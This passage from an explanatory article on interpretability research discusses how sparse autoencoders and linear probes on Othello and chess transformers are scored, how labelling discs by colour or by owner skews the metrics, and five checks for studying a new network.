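where $a$ is a direction for the disc's owner and $b$ a direction for the turn. The product can do far less than a hidden layer with hundreds of units. If it recovered colours as well as the original non-linear probes did, this would support Nanda's conjecture that those probes combined the relative board with the turn.

### Features found without labels

Sparse autoencoders look for features without being told what to find. A sparse autoencoder approximates each activation vector $x$ as

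$$x \approx \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + b$$

where the $d_i$ are learned directions, $b$ is a constant vector, and each $f_i(x)$ measures how strongly feature $i$ is active. Training penalises the autoencoder for using many features at once, so only a few are active for any given position. No board labels enter the training, but researchers need labels afterwards to find out what the features mean.

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* trained more than 500 autoencoders on an Othello network and more than 500 on a chess network, using activations after the sixth layer. It scores them on coverage and board reconstruction. Coverage is the average, across properties of the board such as a particular piece on a particular square, of the F1 score of the single feature that best detects each property. For board reconstruction, 1,000 games are used to find features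 that, when active, correctly indicate a property at least 95% of the time. The score measures how well those features alone can rebuild the boards in another 1,000 games, not counting empty squares.

With the wrong labels, coverage can rank a less informative feature above a more informative one. Suppose a feature is active exactly when a certain square is MINE, and a researcher scores it as a detector of black discs. If colours and turns are balanced, half of its detections are black discs, and it finds half of the black discs. Precision and recall are both 0.5, so

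$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 + 0.5} = 0.5$$

A feature that is active whenever the square is filled also has a precision of 0.5, but it finds every black disc. Its score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 1}{0.5 + 1} \approx 0.67$$

The second feature carries no information about who owns the disc, yet it gets the higher score. Neither feature reaches the 95% precision required for board reconstruction.

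Reconstruction could still succeed with colour labels if the autoencoder had learned combined features. One feature might detect "MINE and Black to move" and another "YOURS and White to move". Each would be active only for black discs, and together they would detect every black disc. Because the scoring rule accepts a property when any suitable feature is active, it can combine features in a way that a linear probe can't. A good score with absolute labels therefore wouldn't show that the network stores colours linearly.

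*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* defines the properties it scores, 128 for Othello and 768 for chess, in terms of black and white pieces. However, one of its examples is a chess feature that detects a knight on f3 "owned by the player to move". The chess boards all come from White's turns, when that knight is white, so the scores are consistent with describing the pieces by colour or by player. The paper acknowledges that its measures are sensitive to researchers' preconceptions.

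*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) defines the same 768 chess properties by colour, from the white king to the black king. This makes no difference if all the positions come from one player's turns, but if they come from both players' turns, it would penalise features that track which player owns a piece.

These measures have been of limited help in choosing between autoencoders. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found no significant advantage for its new design over four others on board games. The new design did somewhat worse when more than about 150 features were active at once. The paper suggests this may be partly because the chess network has only 512 dimensions, so 150 features use a large share of its capacity.

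In an early attempt on Othello-GPT, sparse autoencoders found only 9 of 180 board features, according to a 2024 report by Robert Aizi cited in *How GPT learns layer by layer* (Du, Hong and Imran, 2025). The total of 180 would correspond to three labels for each of the 60 playable squares. The low count could mean that the autoencoders failed to capture the board, or that they split it into features that don't each match one square and one label.

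Cao and colleagues tested autoencoders without having to choose between labelling the discs by colour and by owner. They measured how far the activations move from one turn to the next, compared this with the usual distance at that point in a game, and used the change around each move to detect illegal moves. With the raw activations, an illegal move received a higher score than a legal one about 68% of the time, where chance is 50%. With features from the best of eight autoencoders, this rose to about 75%. Whether a move is legal doesn't depend on how researchers label the discs, so the scores don't either, and they can't show which labelling the features follow.

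To learn what each feature represents, researchers could score it against both labellings, using positions from both players' turns. A feature for ownership should score well only with relative labels, and a feature for colour only with absolute ones. A feature that combines ownership with the turn would have high precision with both labellings but would miss about half the cases.

### Checks for a new model

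The Othello and chess studies support five checks for anyone who wants to know how a new network labels its pieces.

1. Try both labellings. Train linear probes for absolute and relative labels on the same activations, at every layer and on both players' turns. Score filled squares separately, because empty ones inflate the accuracy. If both probes succeed, the network may hold both formats. If both fail, the squares may be mirrored, or the network may use labels that nobody has tried yet.

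2. Split the data by turn. A linear probe that fails on all positions but succeeds on each player's turns separately suggests that the code changes with the turn. This check works even before anyone has thought of the right labels. Nanda used it with black, white and empty.

3. Test transfer. Apply the probe trained on Black's turns to White's turns without retraining it. Correct answers point to colour, and answers with black and white reversed point to ownership, as in Othello-GPT. If the answers fit neither pattern, the network may mirror the squares or use different directions for each player.

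4. Edit the turn. Change only the direction that represents whose turn it is, at several layers, and see which player's moves the network predicts. A switch after an edit in the middle layers would suggest that the network converts colours late. Researchers should also add the same piece direction on both players' turns, since an edit on one player's turns can't separate colour from ownership.

5. Examine passes. Score the probe separately on positions that follow an odd number of passes. When passes are too rare, researchers can insert a move that only the opponent could legally make, as Cao and colleagues did to study illegal moves. Suppose Black is due to move and the inserted move is legal only for White. A network that follows the move number should predict White's moves next, while one that infers a skipped turn should predict Black's.
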